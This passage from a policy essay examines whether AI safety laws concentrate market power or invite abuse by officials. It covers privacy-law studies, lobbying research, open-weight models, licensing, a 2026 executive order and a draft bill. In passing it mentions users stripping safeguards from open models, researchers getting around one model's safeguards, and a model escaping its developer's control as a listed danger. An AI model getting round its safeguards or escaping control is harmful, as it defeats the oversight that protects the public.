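| All vendors | 146 | 171 | +0.6% |
| Advertising | 348 | 436 | +6.3% |
| Hosting | 1,892 | 1,936 | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | 4,116 | 4,355 | −0.2% |
| Social media | 4,251 | 4,412 | −3.6% |

The index for all vendors is low partly because it combines companies that don't compete with each other, so the 17% rise matters more than the level. Google and Facebook account for the whole rise. Without them, the index fell slightly, from 46 to 43. The law seems to have helped those two companies rather than larger vendors in general.

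The small vendors lost market share because websites dropped them, whether or not they could afford to comply, which is slightly different from the mechanism in the invented example. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites preferred large vendors because they had better products or seemed legally safer. Concentration rose by similar amounts on sites that asked visitors for consent and on sites that didn't, which suggests that the websites' decisions caused the increase, rather than their visitors' choices. The same could easily happen in AI. A hospital that worries about being sued may choose the supplier with the biggest legal department, and exempting small suppliers from the rule would not reassure it.

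By the end of 2018 the overall effect had disappeared, though advertising was still more concentrated than before. It is hard to know why. Regulators did little to enforce the law at first and fined nobody in this industry until December 2020, so websites may have gone back to their old vendors. The use of vendors had also been growing for years, and the study had no clean control group to show what 2018 would have looked like without the law. It also had no price data, so it couldn't show whether Google or Facebook charged more as a result.

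Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues found similar results in different data. They followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and found that after the GDPR took effect, sites used fewer vendors and the vendor market became more concentrated. Even websites aimed at people outside the EU cut back, though the law did not bind them, which is one reason it is hard to find a control group for measuring the law's effects.

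### The disappearing apps

The main study of the effect on very small businesses is *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The store had 2.8 million apps at the end of 2017 and lost almost a third of them within a year. About 100,000 apps typically disappeared each quarter, but 600,000 did in the quarter when the GDPR took effect. The apps that left had few users and together held about 3% of the market.

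The fall in new apps was more serious. Entry dropped by 47.2%, and the number of new apps that went on to reach 100,000 installations dropped by 40%. These similar drops suggest that developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, and that the cost of the law kept out many future successes as well as bad apps. Using a model of demand, the researchers estimated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one.

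Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns disputed much of this in a response on a University of Oxford website (2022). Google had announced in December 2017 that it would remove outdated apps, and it was also removing apps that broke its privacy rules. Its store lost 116,654 apps on one day in late March, well before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store had no similar drop, although European users and the GDPR mattered there too. Kollnig and Binns concluded that the study had largely measured Google's own removal of apps.

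This is a strong criticism of the exit figures. Janßen and colleagues considered Google's policies but decided the timing didn't fit, and they did not discuss this clean-up. Their other evidence doesn't settle the matter. For instance, apps that asked for sensitive permissions were about twice as likely to disappear, but a purge of apps with privacy problems would produce the same pattern. In the year after the law took effect, 42% of apps from EU developers disappeared, compared with 38% to 50% in six countries outside the EU, so either the law or something else affected developers everywhere.

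The number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's clean-up can't explain, though a maturing market might. So the evidence that the GDPR discouraged new apps is stronger than the evidence that it drove out existing ones. Neither result measures concentration, since an app store can lose a million little-used apps with almost no effect on the HHI.

Johnson later surveyed the field in *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation* and found that most studies report harm to firms, including harm to competition and innovation. Some also find improvements in privacy. Much of this research lacks a good control group.

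The GDPR differs from frontier AI laws in two ways that matter for competition. It limits the sharing of data between companies, which helps a company that already has plenty of its own, while a duty to publish a safety document has no such effect. It also applies to millions of tiny developers, whereas legislators have mostly aimed frontier AI laws at a few large ones. A narrow AI rule would therefore probably harm competition less than the privacy studies suggest. The studies are a better guide to a broad rule that covers everyone who builds or adapts a model.

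### How companies shape the rules

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that established companies often want regulation because it keeps competitors out. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* applies the idea to AI, arguing that when lawmakers rely on established companies for expertise, they end up with "guardrails that double as moats". This is plausible but hard to check, because companies do most of their lobbying in private.

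One way to find out is to ask the people who see it happen. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, held 17 interviews in early 2024 with experts on AI policy, including congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. None of them worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The researchers showed them a list of ways in which an industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered most in AI. Four came up in more than half of the interviews:

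- Agenda-setting (15 of 17). Companies steer the conversation toward some problems and away from others, or offer their own practices as the default standard.
- Advocacy (13). They lobby officials directly, at private meetings and dinners as well as at hearings.
- Academic capture (10). They pay for research and control the computing power that researchers need, which affects what academics study and tell policymakers.
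- Information management (9). They know far more about their systems than officials do and can choose what to reveal.

Agenda-setting is particularly relevant to disclosure rules. Anthropic and other companies had already published voluntary safety policies, and some of the experts worried that these would effectively set the agenda for regulation. Wei and colleagues add that self-regulation can be beneficial and isn't necessarily manipulation. But a former congressional staffer described how it could hurt rivals when a large company asks the government to make its existing practices compulsory. The company's own costs would barely change, while its competitors would have to spend money to catch up.

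Few of the others worried about this, and most feared that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed the use of regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One said AI companies had no reason to build barriers to competition yet because they hadn't turned their products into successful businesses. That reason no longer applies, since Anthropic alone takes in billions of dollars a year. The other, an economist, said that barriers to entry created by regulation don't matter "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", an argument that has held up better.

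In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (June 2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues tried to count instances of capture in the news. They listed 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and bribery to "hyping technologies" and "playing victim", and looked for them in 100 articles. Experts had collected 25 of the articles, and the other 75 were Reuters stories published around three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The researchers found 249 instances. The most common accompanying arguments were that regulation stifles innovation and that it is red tape.

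The total depends heavily on judgment. Two people read each article separately, and before they discussed their answers, they agreed completely on 21 articles and their answers did not overlap at all on 35. The total also depends on who picked the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' selection and 3% of the Reuters stories, and the revolving door between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5% respectively. The experts had been collecting stories about capture, so we would expect them to find more of it.

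Neither study can show that influence changed a law, because interviews record what informed people believe and news coverage records what reporters found worth writing about. Showing an effect would require an estimate of what the law would have said without the lobbying, perhaps made by comparing successive drafts with what each company asked for. Birhane and colleagues say that their results do not address causation. Wei and colleagues use a demanding definition of capture that requires both industry influence and an outcome that harms the public, and most of their experts did not think American AI policy had reached that point. The experts also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they might not have agreed on which outcomes were harmful.

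Still, both studies suggest that companies push for weaker rules at least as often as for rules that burden their competitors. Small companies also push for weaker rules. Two of the experts mentioned the French start-up Mistral, whose co-founder Cédric O, a former government official, lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company. Wei and colleagues also doubt that some accusations of capture are sincere. A company that doesn't want to be regulated can say that regulation would only help its larger rivals, whether or not that is true.

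Both weak and strict rules can leave power concentrated in a few companies. A disclosure law without its important parts, for example, leaves large companies as powerful and secretive as before. A company's support for a rule is therefore poor evidence of the rule's effects. The company may want to burden its competitors or prevent a stronger rule, and it may also sincerely think the rule is a good idea.

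### Open-weight models as a counterweight

The owner of a closed model sets its price and terms and can cut off access, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it switched off Fable 5 for everyone. With an open-weight model, a customer can run a copy or choose among companies that host it, and no single company can withdraw it. Ball and Kokotajlo both came to value open models for this reason.

On July 24, 2026, a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft asked American policymakers to promote open-weight models. Meta and Palantir also signed, Fortune (2026) reported. In the letter, published by Microsoft (2026), the signers argue that open weights create competition, which keeps the gains from AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". They also have commercial reasons to favour open weights. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and cloud companies can charge for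 hosting models that others paid to train. These companies are already large, and open weights could make them more powerful even while weakening the owners of closed models.

There is some evidence of real competition. *State of AI* (2026) analysed traffic on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many different models. Closed models handled about 70% of the text on average, but the share handled by Chinese open-weight models grew from almost nothing in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks. People who use such a service can switch models easily, so they may be more sensitive to price than most customers. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites research on one marketplace where the shares of open and closed models moved with their relative prices and abilities, as they would if customers treated them as substitutes. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to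 the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) includes one developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted coding costs about 10 dollars with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek.

Open weights can also make customers more dependent on a model's developer, though. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) points out that openness makes a model cheaper to adapt, so customers invest more in it and may then be reluctant to leave. Developers have published more than 150,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. But much of what people build around an open model is public, which makes it easier to switch to a competitor later.

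How well open models check the largest companies also depends on how far they lag behind closed models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* found no visible tendency for closed models to pull away. In the LessWrong post *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) disagrees, arguing that the frontier companies' internal models are far ahead at AI research and that the gap is probably widening. He works for a company that serves open models, so he has no obvious reason to understate their abilities.

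These claims may both be true, because danielms is talking about models that companies use internally and have not released. In that case, open weights protect customers against high prices today but do much less about the danger that worried Kokotajlo, that a company keeps its best systems for itself and uses them to build better ones. Also, only a few companies have enough computing power to run millions of copies of a model, even if anyone can download its parameters.

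Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, as Hedlin notes, so the check they place on American companies also depends on politics. It lasts only if Chinese companies keep publishing their models and the American government keeps letting people use them.

### Rules that assume the developer stays in control

A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it, cut off a dangerous user, fix a flaw or shut the model down. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses this control over the copies, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

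A law can therefore exclude open-weight models without mentioning them, by requiring something that depends on control, such as monitoring users or being able to withdraw the model. Many open developers publish rules about how people may use their models, but *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that they struggle to enforce these rules, because people often run the models on their own machines and the developers would face substantial legal barriers. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) describes duties to answer for downstream use as "intrinsically challenging, if not impossible" for open developers to meet. Money does not solve this problem, because even a company that could pay the 5 million dollars in the invented example many times over could not recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

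Such a law could also reduce disclosure. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) found that developers of open models were more transparent than other developers, often by a significant margin. It warned that liability for a model's outputs, or a duty to monitor all downstream use, could reduce transparency by making open models much harder to build.

Restrictions on open models became an urgent issue in the summer of 2026. A week after the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, Lambert and Xu wrote in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (2026) that new American rules could ban open models "inadvertently or intentionally". By July the Trump administration was considering limits on open models, and the coalition wrote its letter partly in response. OpenAI and Google signed it a few days late. Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not sign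 but said it opposed a ban. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), Masnick accused the company of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good. Anthropic would gain commercially from restrictions on open models and Nvidia would lose, so neither company's position is much evidence of whether restrictions are wise.

The safety concern is real in any case. Users can often remove an open model's safeguards easily, and nobody can fix a flaw in every copy. When researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic could take the model offline. If it had published the weights, the Commerce Department could not have forced it to withdraw the model, and Anthropic could not have protected anyone from the flaw. Open weights limit what officials and companies can do, whether they are abusing their power or trying to stop a disaster.

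Careful drafting can avoid part of this conflict. A developer can test a model and publish the results before releasing the weights, so these duties treat open and closed models alike. Legislators can limit other duties, such as monitoring and shutdown, to copies the developer runs itself. But if a model were so dangerous that someone had to be able to switch it off, that exception would defeat the purpose of the rule. Legislators would then have to decide whether the danger justified preventing open release, which is one of the main checks on large companies.

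### Whether compliance matters next to the cost of computing

Compliance costs may look trivial beside the cost of building a frontier model. If a training run costs a billion dollars, the 5 million for compliance adds half a percent. That extra cost will not deter any company that can raise the billion, and companies that cannot were never going to be rivals. The economist in the interviews was making this point, and it is the best reply to the claim that safety rules will hand the industry to a few very large companies, which already have most of it.

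In a 2023 commentary for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, Georg Riekeles and Max von Thun argued that a handful of technology companies had used their control of computing power, data and expertise to get ahead in AI. Smaller developers had to sign one-sided deals with these companies to get access to those resources. They added that even a competitive market would have room for only a few developers of large models. They concluded that governments should enforce competition law more forcefully and put heavier duties on the dominant companies, perhaps by legally requiring them to act in others' interests, as a trustee must, or by treating them as public utilities.

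The proposal would do well on the concentration test, since only the largest companies would bear the burden, but worse on the abuse test. A duty to behave "fairly and in the public interest" is so open to interpretation that an official with a grudge could find a breach in almost anything a company does.

The argument from computing costs is convincing for a narrow rule that applies only to companies training the most expensive models. It is weaker for a rule that also covers start-ups that adapt someone else's model or universities that train small ones, because these developers spend far less than a billion dollars on their models. The argument is also only about money. A licence that takes a year to obtain could put a new company out of business even if it had plenty of cash, and customers may still prefer a big supplier for legal safety, as websites apparently did in 2018. And if training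 a capable model becomes much cheaper, legal costs will be a larger share of a newcomer's spending.

The direct cost of a disclosure rule is probably a minor problem for frontier developers. Legislators who care about concentration of power should worry more about whether the rule makes it impossible to publish a model's weights and whether the companies it covers wrote the standard themselves.

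## Powers to approve or stop a release

A government that can keep a model off the market controls most of a frontier developer's income, whereas a duty to publish a safety document costs the developer little. Lawmakers can choose among at least four designs: licensing, government review without a veto, a court order against one named model, and liability after harm occurs.

| Design | Who decides | On what standard | Who bears delay | Abuse test | Concentration test |
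|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | An agency | Usually that the model is safe enough | The developer | Poor: officials can stop a release by doing nothing | Poor: a newcomer waits before it can earn anything |
| Review without a veto | Formally the developer | Often none in law | The developer, if it dares not refuse | Depends on the officials' other powers | Poor if only large companies know the terms |
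| Court order | A judge, at the government's request | Whatever danger the statute defines | The public, until the judge rules | Good | Fairly good |
| Liability | A judge or jury, after the harm | Usually whether the developer took reasonable care | The victims | Good | Mixed |

These entries describe a typical version of each design. Drafting can change them a good deal.

### Licensing

A developer that needs a licence submits its evidence and cannot legally release its system until the licence is granted. An official who wants to hurt the company can therefore delay the release by asking for another round of tests, without having to issue an order or give a reason.

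In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made the best-known case for considering licences anyway. They argued that a new model can have dangerous abilities that nobody predicted or noticed, that developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is widely available, and that capabilities spread quickly, which lets people get around safeguards. If these claims are true, a regulator that waits for evidence of harm will often act too late, so somebody has to check the model before release.

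They wanted safety standards, reporting duties that would let regulators see what developers were doing, and a way to enforce the standards. They thought voluntary certification would probably not be enough, and suggested either an authority that could punish violations or licences for deploying, and potentially developing, frontier models. A risk assessment would determine whether a developer could release a model freely, release it with extra safeguards, or not release it at all.

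"Frontier AI Regulation" is fairly cautious about licensing. It warns of overregulation and of "stymieing innovation", but also of moving too slowly, and it admits that its definition of a frontier model is not precise enough for a law. The definition covers models that *could* be dangerous, because many of the checks have to happen before anyone knows whether a model is. A licensing law on this basis has to catch some harmless models, and it matters for the abuse test because somebody has to judge which models "could" do serious damage. The paper suggests a very large amount of computing as a first approximation, which leaves officials less to decide but is a weak indicator of danger.

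The contributors included academics, think-tank researchers and people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The company affiliations may concern readers who worry about regulatory capture, though being listed as a contributor did not imply agreement with every claim.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton made the main objection in the same year, in comments to the US government that they wrote with colleagues at Stanford. They argued in *Three Ideas for Regulating Generative AI*, their summary of those comments on AI Snake Oil, that requiring licences to develop AI would concentrate development in the hands of a few companies. They accepted that open models carry risks. They proposed making developers evaluate open models transparently before release, regulating the products that companies build on them, and strengthening whatever an attacker would target. For instance, if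 people use AI to find holes in software, the government should spend more on fixing software.

A licensing requirement puts newcomers at a disadvantage that an ordinary compliance cost doesn't. Suppose a start-up spends 20 million dollars a month and waits six months for its first licence. It will have spent 120 million dollars before it can sell anything, while an established company can keep selling the model that the agency approved last year. This objection to licensing, like the one to compliance costs, is weaker if the rule applies only to billion-dollar training runs. It is very strong for open-weight models, because the agency would have to decide whether each modified copy needs its own licence.

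Kapoor and Narayanan developed their objection into a broader theory in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they group licences with other attempts to limit who can have powerful AI and argue for making society more resilient instead. The 2023 paper had too many contributors for them to share a single later position, but some have turned to other remedies or concerns. Miles Brundage, who was at OpenAI when he worked on it, later founded an organisation that promotes outside audits of AI companies. Justin Bullock co-wrote the 2025 paper on the "narrow corridor" between a despotic state and overly powerful companies.

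Politicians have moved further away from licensing developers than scholars have. One model bill, which Mowshowitz described in *RTFB*, would have created a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration with emergency powers and authority to monitor hardware. Congress did not pass it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most pro-regulatory state bills failed to win support, while modest ones that resemble existing industry practice became law. The main federal bill of 2026, the FRONTIER Act, includes licensing only for the evaluators who check developers' models. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan negotiated the bill for months, and LawAI, a legal research organisation, reports that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos prompted Trahan to join.

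### Review without a veto: Executive Order 14409

Mythos also prompted the federal government's first real attempt at pre-release review. President Trump planned to sign an order in May giving the government 90 days to review each new model, but he canceled hours before the ceremony, saying he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. The version he signed on June 2 allows 30 days. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, his adviser David Sacks called the change a "game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying their releases.

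Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), deals with new models. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified set of tests that measures how good a model is at hacking. A model that scores above a certain threshold is a "covered frontier model". Because the tests measure only hacking ability, a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

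The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, sets the threshold. The director has to consult civilian officials but doesn't need their consent. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the director also decides which individual models are over the threshold. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that advises companies on the order, assumes so, and points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model qualifies, because the criteria are secret. The public usually gets to comment on a federal standard, but not on these criteria. Agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told companies that they can decline the program but not the label.

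A participating developer gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". These are organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get the model early so that they can fix their systems before attackers have it. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does, and the order does not limit the partners' head start. The government and the developer choose the partners together. Ropes & Gray warned that this could create a tier of companies with preferential access to the best models. That would be a problem for the concentration test even if every partner had a good reason to be on the list.

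The order has no pass mark and no procedure for what happens after the 30 days, because section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only what officials can do under that section. Section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal powers unchanged, and ten days after the order was signed, the Commerce Department used one of them, export control, against Anthropic.

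Section 5 also provides that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, a routine clause in executive orders. A company that believes the review has become a licence in practice therefore cannot sue to enforce the promise in Section 3(c). It could still sue under a statute or the Constitution, as Anthropic did over the Pentagon's designation.

The review is therefore weak on paper. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, noted that the review would have gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow or if 30 days were too short to find the risks. It suggested that Congress consider making some testing compulsory.

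### How a voluntary scheme becomes compulsory

Companies may not feel free to refuse when officials ask them to delay a release. A developer that expects its new model to earn $20 million a day would lose $600 million by waiting 30 days, if it never made up those sales. An order keeping the model off the market for 200 days would cost it $4 billion, so agreeing to wait is cheaper on average if the developer thinks refusing has more than a 15% chance of provoking such an order. The officials don't have to threaten anyone, and if the company agrees, there is no order for a judge to review.

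In late June, the US government asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners, and officials approved access case by case, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that this was in effect a system of "soft compliance" in which a company had no room to refuse once the White House saw a national security risk.

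*Locked Down*, by the policy writer Anton Leicht, describes what might happen once the NSA sees every model first and has four weeks to consider it. After a briefing on a frightening feature, officials will realise that they could act. They may delay a release without forbidding it, by running tests slowly or responding later than promised. This informal power can be more dangerous than a formal one because courts usually want a final decision to review, which makes a late evaluation much harder for a company to challenge than a formal refusal.

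Ropes & Gray also expects some pressure from within the industry, because if most developers take part, those that stay out will look careless. Leicht thinks companies cooperate partly because they fear what the administration might otherwise do and partly because they are increasingly alarmed by their own products. Universal participation is therefore not proof of coercion.

The agencies roughly met their August 1 deadline. On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On August 4 more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, discussed the framework with officials and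 learned that it would exempt open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). Some attendees still wanted another meeting to settle details. Shortly before the August 4 meeting, five Democratic senators had written to the White House asking for its criteria and for clear rules in place of changing instructions.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents on September 1. In the group's view, the executive branch was now choosing which companies could release their products, without any legislation authorising it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). A week later, more than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy favours the largest developers, because officials had shown the framework to selected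 companies and largely left out smaller and open-source ones (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

The government agreed in September to a process for handling the request for records, but on October 30 it refused to release any. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the withheld records total 60 pages and include a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated July 31. Another 28 records, nearly all emails, told AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access. The earliest is from June 25, so officials were approving customers five weeks before the date on the framework. The government cited a draft executive order from May as the legal authority for the scheme, but withheld that too. No court had ruled on the refusal by early November.

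Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A list of organisations still fixing their systems would interest attackers, and it comes from companies' confidential customer lists. Hackers seem much less likely to benefit from knowing the scheme's legal basis or how long a review may take. The exemption for open-weight models helps avoid concentrating power, since their developers face no delay. A new developer of closed models is in the worst position, because it may have to follow rules that only its larger competitors have read.

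### A court order: Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic spent the first half of 2026 fighting a government order, and was subjected to another at the end of that period. In June, before the second order, it called for a law that would let governments block dangerous deployments. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes the proposal. Members of Congress wanted to see the proposal as a bill, and the company quietly gave some of them a draft, which Politico published on October 16.

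Under the draft bill, the Commerce Department could not stop a model on its own. It would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than a billion dollars in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, adds that one court in Washington would hear all the cases and could suspend a model for an initial 45 days. The 37-page text was unfinished, with an empty findings section and some penalties left blank. Outside evaluators would examine each covered model every 180 days and report any imminent danger to Commerce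 within 72 hours.

Officials would find it hard to use this power for other purposes. They would need evidence of a listed danger, and a supplier's attitude or remarks to the press would not count. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department. That phrase is probably a response to the Pentagon litigation, in which the Washington appeals court deferred heavily to the government on national security and ruled against Anthropic.

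The power would also be hard to use for its proper purpose. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Commerce would have to make its own detailed case, separate from anything the evaluators had found. The judge would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that nothing required the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market. Commerce could never set standards for what counts as a safe model, while states would lose much of their power to write their own. Hashim did say the draft had good provisions on security and on AI that automates AI research.

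Huxiu's *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案* (2026), a Chinese commentary, pointed out that no publicly known AI accident would have met the threshold. This is a fairly weak criticism, since the bill is about catastrophes and there hasn't been one yet. The word "imminent" is more worrying, because evaluators may be able to show that a model could help someone build a weapon long before they can show that anyone is about to do it.

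Huxiu also argued that the draft would protect Anthropic from competitors. By its count, only OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI are large enough to be covered, and all of them can afford to comply. A company that grew past the threshold would have to set up a safety team, evaluations and reporting all at once. But a newcomer would have no obligations until it had hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue or was spending a billion a year on research, when it could presumably pay for them. The blocking power adds hardly any cost unless the government goes to court, though in that case a smaller company would be more likely than Google to give in.

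Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics within days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reproduces his statement and argues with it line by line. Cimino said that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse, but he accepted that too strict a standard would leave the government unable to act in a real emergency. He promised new wording on the preemption of state law and thought it was probably time to re-evaluate the risk thresholds. He offered to discuss the standard for blocking a model further but proposed no new text for it.

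Mowshowitz instead wants the government to take the model down first and argue about it later. He takes the danger of abuse seriously, but argues that a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He adds that the government already does this in practice, as it did with Fable 5, so a formal power with a quick route to court would be an improvement. This is a good argument for acting first in emergencies, but it would be a bad way to handle ordinary disputes, since a developer can lose most of its customers before the case is decided.

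The draft may also let the government repeat what it did in June. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would bar any other agency or official from suspending a model, but Cimino said that it would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. The June letter only required a licence for foreign users, so it did not formally suspend anything. If export controls survive in their present form, Commerce could send another such letter without going before the judge. Anthropic's bill would then fail to stop the kind of improvised order that has hurt Anthropic more than any other company.

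### Liability after harm

In 2024 Anthropic preferred to leave such powers out of the law. In its letter on SB 1047, quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, it asked California to drop "pre-harm enforcement" and hold companies responsible for "causing actual catastrophes". It argued that catastrophes were still hypothetical and nobody yet knew the best way to prevent them, so the state should give developers a reason to find out.

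Liability resists abuse by officials well because no official can delay a release, and a court acts only after somebody has suffered a loss. A state attorney general might still bring a weak case against an unpopular company, but would have to prove it in public.

A company can't pay more in damages than it has. Suppose a start-up worth 200 million dollars has a model with a 1% chance of causing 10 billion dollars of damage. The expected damage is 100 million dollars, but the start-up can lose at most 200 million, so its own expected loss is only 2 million. Spending 5 million on a safety measure that removes the risk would be well worth it for society but not for the start-up. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Compulsory insurance would reduce it, but the premiums would burden small companies most, and even Google couldn't cover the damage from a large enough catastrophe.

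Liability is suited to serious harms that still leave someone able to sue and a defendant able to pay. It can also work alongside a power to stop a release, and Anthropic's 2026 draft would leave companies' liability under state common law in place.

### Limits that make a stop power safer

If lawmakers do want a power to stop releases, they can attach limits to it. The events of 2026 suggest which limits officials can get around.

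Published criteria are the easiest to defend, because developers can prepare for a standard they know and outsiders can see when officials depart from it. The NSA could publish which abilities it measures, what happens to a model above the threshold and who makes the decision, while classifying only the tests, much as schools publish the syllabus but keep the exam questions secret. This would address the usual objection to publishing criteria, which is that developers will train their models to pass.

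Deadlines matter most for licensing and review, where delay is the main way officials can abuse their power. American merger law has a deadline that works tolerably well. Companies planning a large merger notify the government and usually wait 30 days. If the government does nothing, they can go ahead, and if it wants to block the deal, it has to ask a court. But officials can extend the deadline by demanding more documents, and companies sometimes withdraw their notice and file again to give a hesitant agency more time. Under a similar rule for AI, an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through by failing to finish its review in time.

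A hearing before the order takes effect would have helped Anthropic, which says it got almost no technical detail before it lost Fable 5. In a real emergency, there may be no time for a hearing. Cimino compared his bill to the law on urgent workplace dangers, and Mowshowitz replied that under that law a court can issue an order without first notifying the employer. But such an order lasts at most five days. AI legislation could similarly let officials stop a model immediately if they provide a sworn statement of the evidence. The order would end within days unless a judge heard both sides and extended it. This would give Mowshowitz most of the speed he wants, while an official acting out of spite would soon have to justify the order to a judge.

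How well judicial review checks officials depends on how much the judge must defer to them. Heavy deference helped the government keep one of its two Pentagon designations. Review "without deference" may go too far the other way, since few judges can evaluate a claim about what a neural network might do. A court could give weight to the technical findings of the people who tested the model, but none to an official's unsupported claim of a threat.

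If an order blocking a release expires after 45 days, officials have to give reasons to extend it, whereas an order that lasts until someone lifts it leaves the company to keep contesting it. Even a 45-day delay would take up a quarter of the useful life of a model that stays competitive for six months. The limit also offers little protection if officials can renew the order on the same evidence.

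Reports to Congress have the worst record, since Hegseth left the required information out of his letters about Anthropic and the designation took effect anyway. Congress could make an order lapse if its report is late or incomplete. It could also ask for annual figures on how many models each agency reviewed and how long each review took, which would reveal delays that never reach a court.

### Dividing the power

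Leicht proposes spreading authority out rather than leaving it all to the intelligence agencies. He doesn't think anyone can stop the government from taking control of frontier AI on security grounds, because the risks are real and the politics favour it, so he wants to shape how it happens. If the intelligence agencies do everything, he argues, their control becomes self-reinforcing, because they classify the important information and then only they can claim the expertise to act on it.

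Leicht wants civilian agencies to stay involved, and is encouraged by the revival of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which had seemed close to shutting down. He also wants legislation from Congress, protection for whistleblowers inside companies and government contractors, and an accident investigation body that, like the one for plane crashes, can demand evidence but not regulate. He would give outside evaluators some authority too, partly because they might become better at testing models than the NSA. He thinks people who fear AI and people who want it everywhere could both support this approach, because both groups distrust the security agencies, though for different reasons.

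Adding agencies is not enough in itself. Executive Order 14409 already involves the Treasury, the Department of War, Homeland Security, Commerce and several White House offices, yet 高 reported in August that nobody had overall charge. It also matters a great deal whether each agency can stop a release alone or needs the others to agree. Imagine three agencies, each with a 10% chance of wrongly wanting to stop a safe model and an 80% chance of rightly wanting to stop a dangerous one. If they judge independently, the rule for combining their votes gives very different results:

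| Rule | Chance of stopping a safe model | Chance of stopping a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Any one agency can stop it | 27.1% | 99.2% |
| Two of the three must agree | 2.8% | 89.6% |
| All three must agree | 0.1% | 51.2% |

A majority rule does better than a single agency on both counts. Current American law is closer to the top row, because Commerce, the Pentagon and others each have powers they can use on their own.

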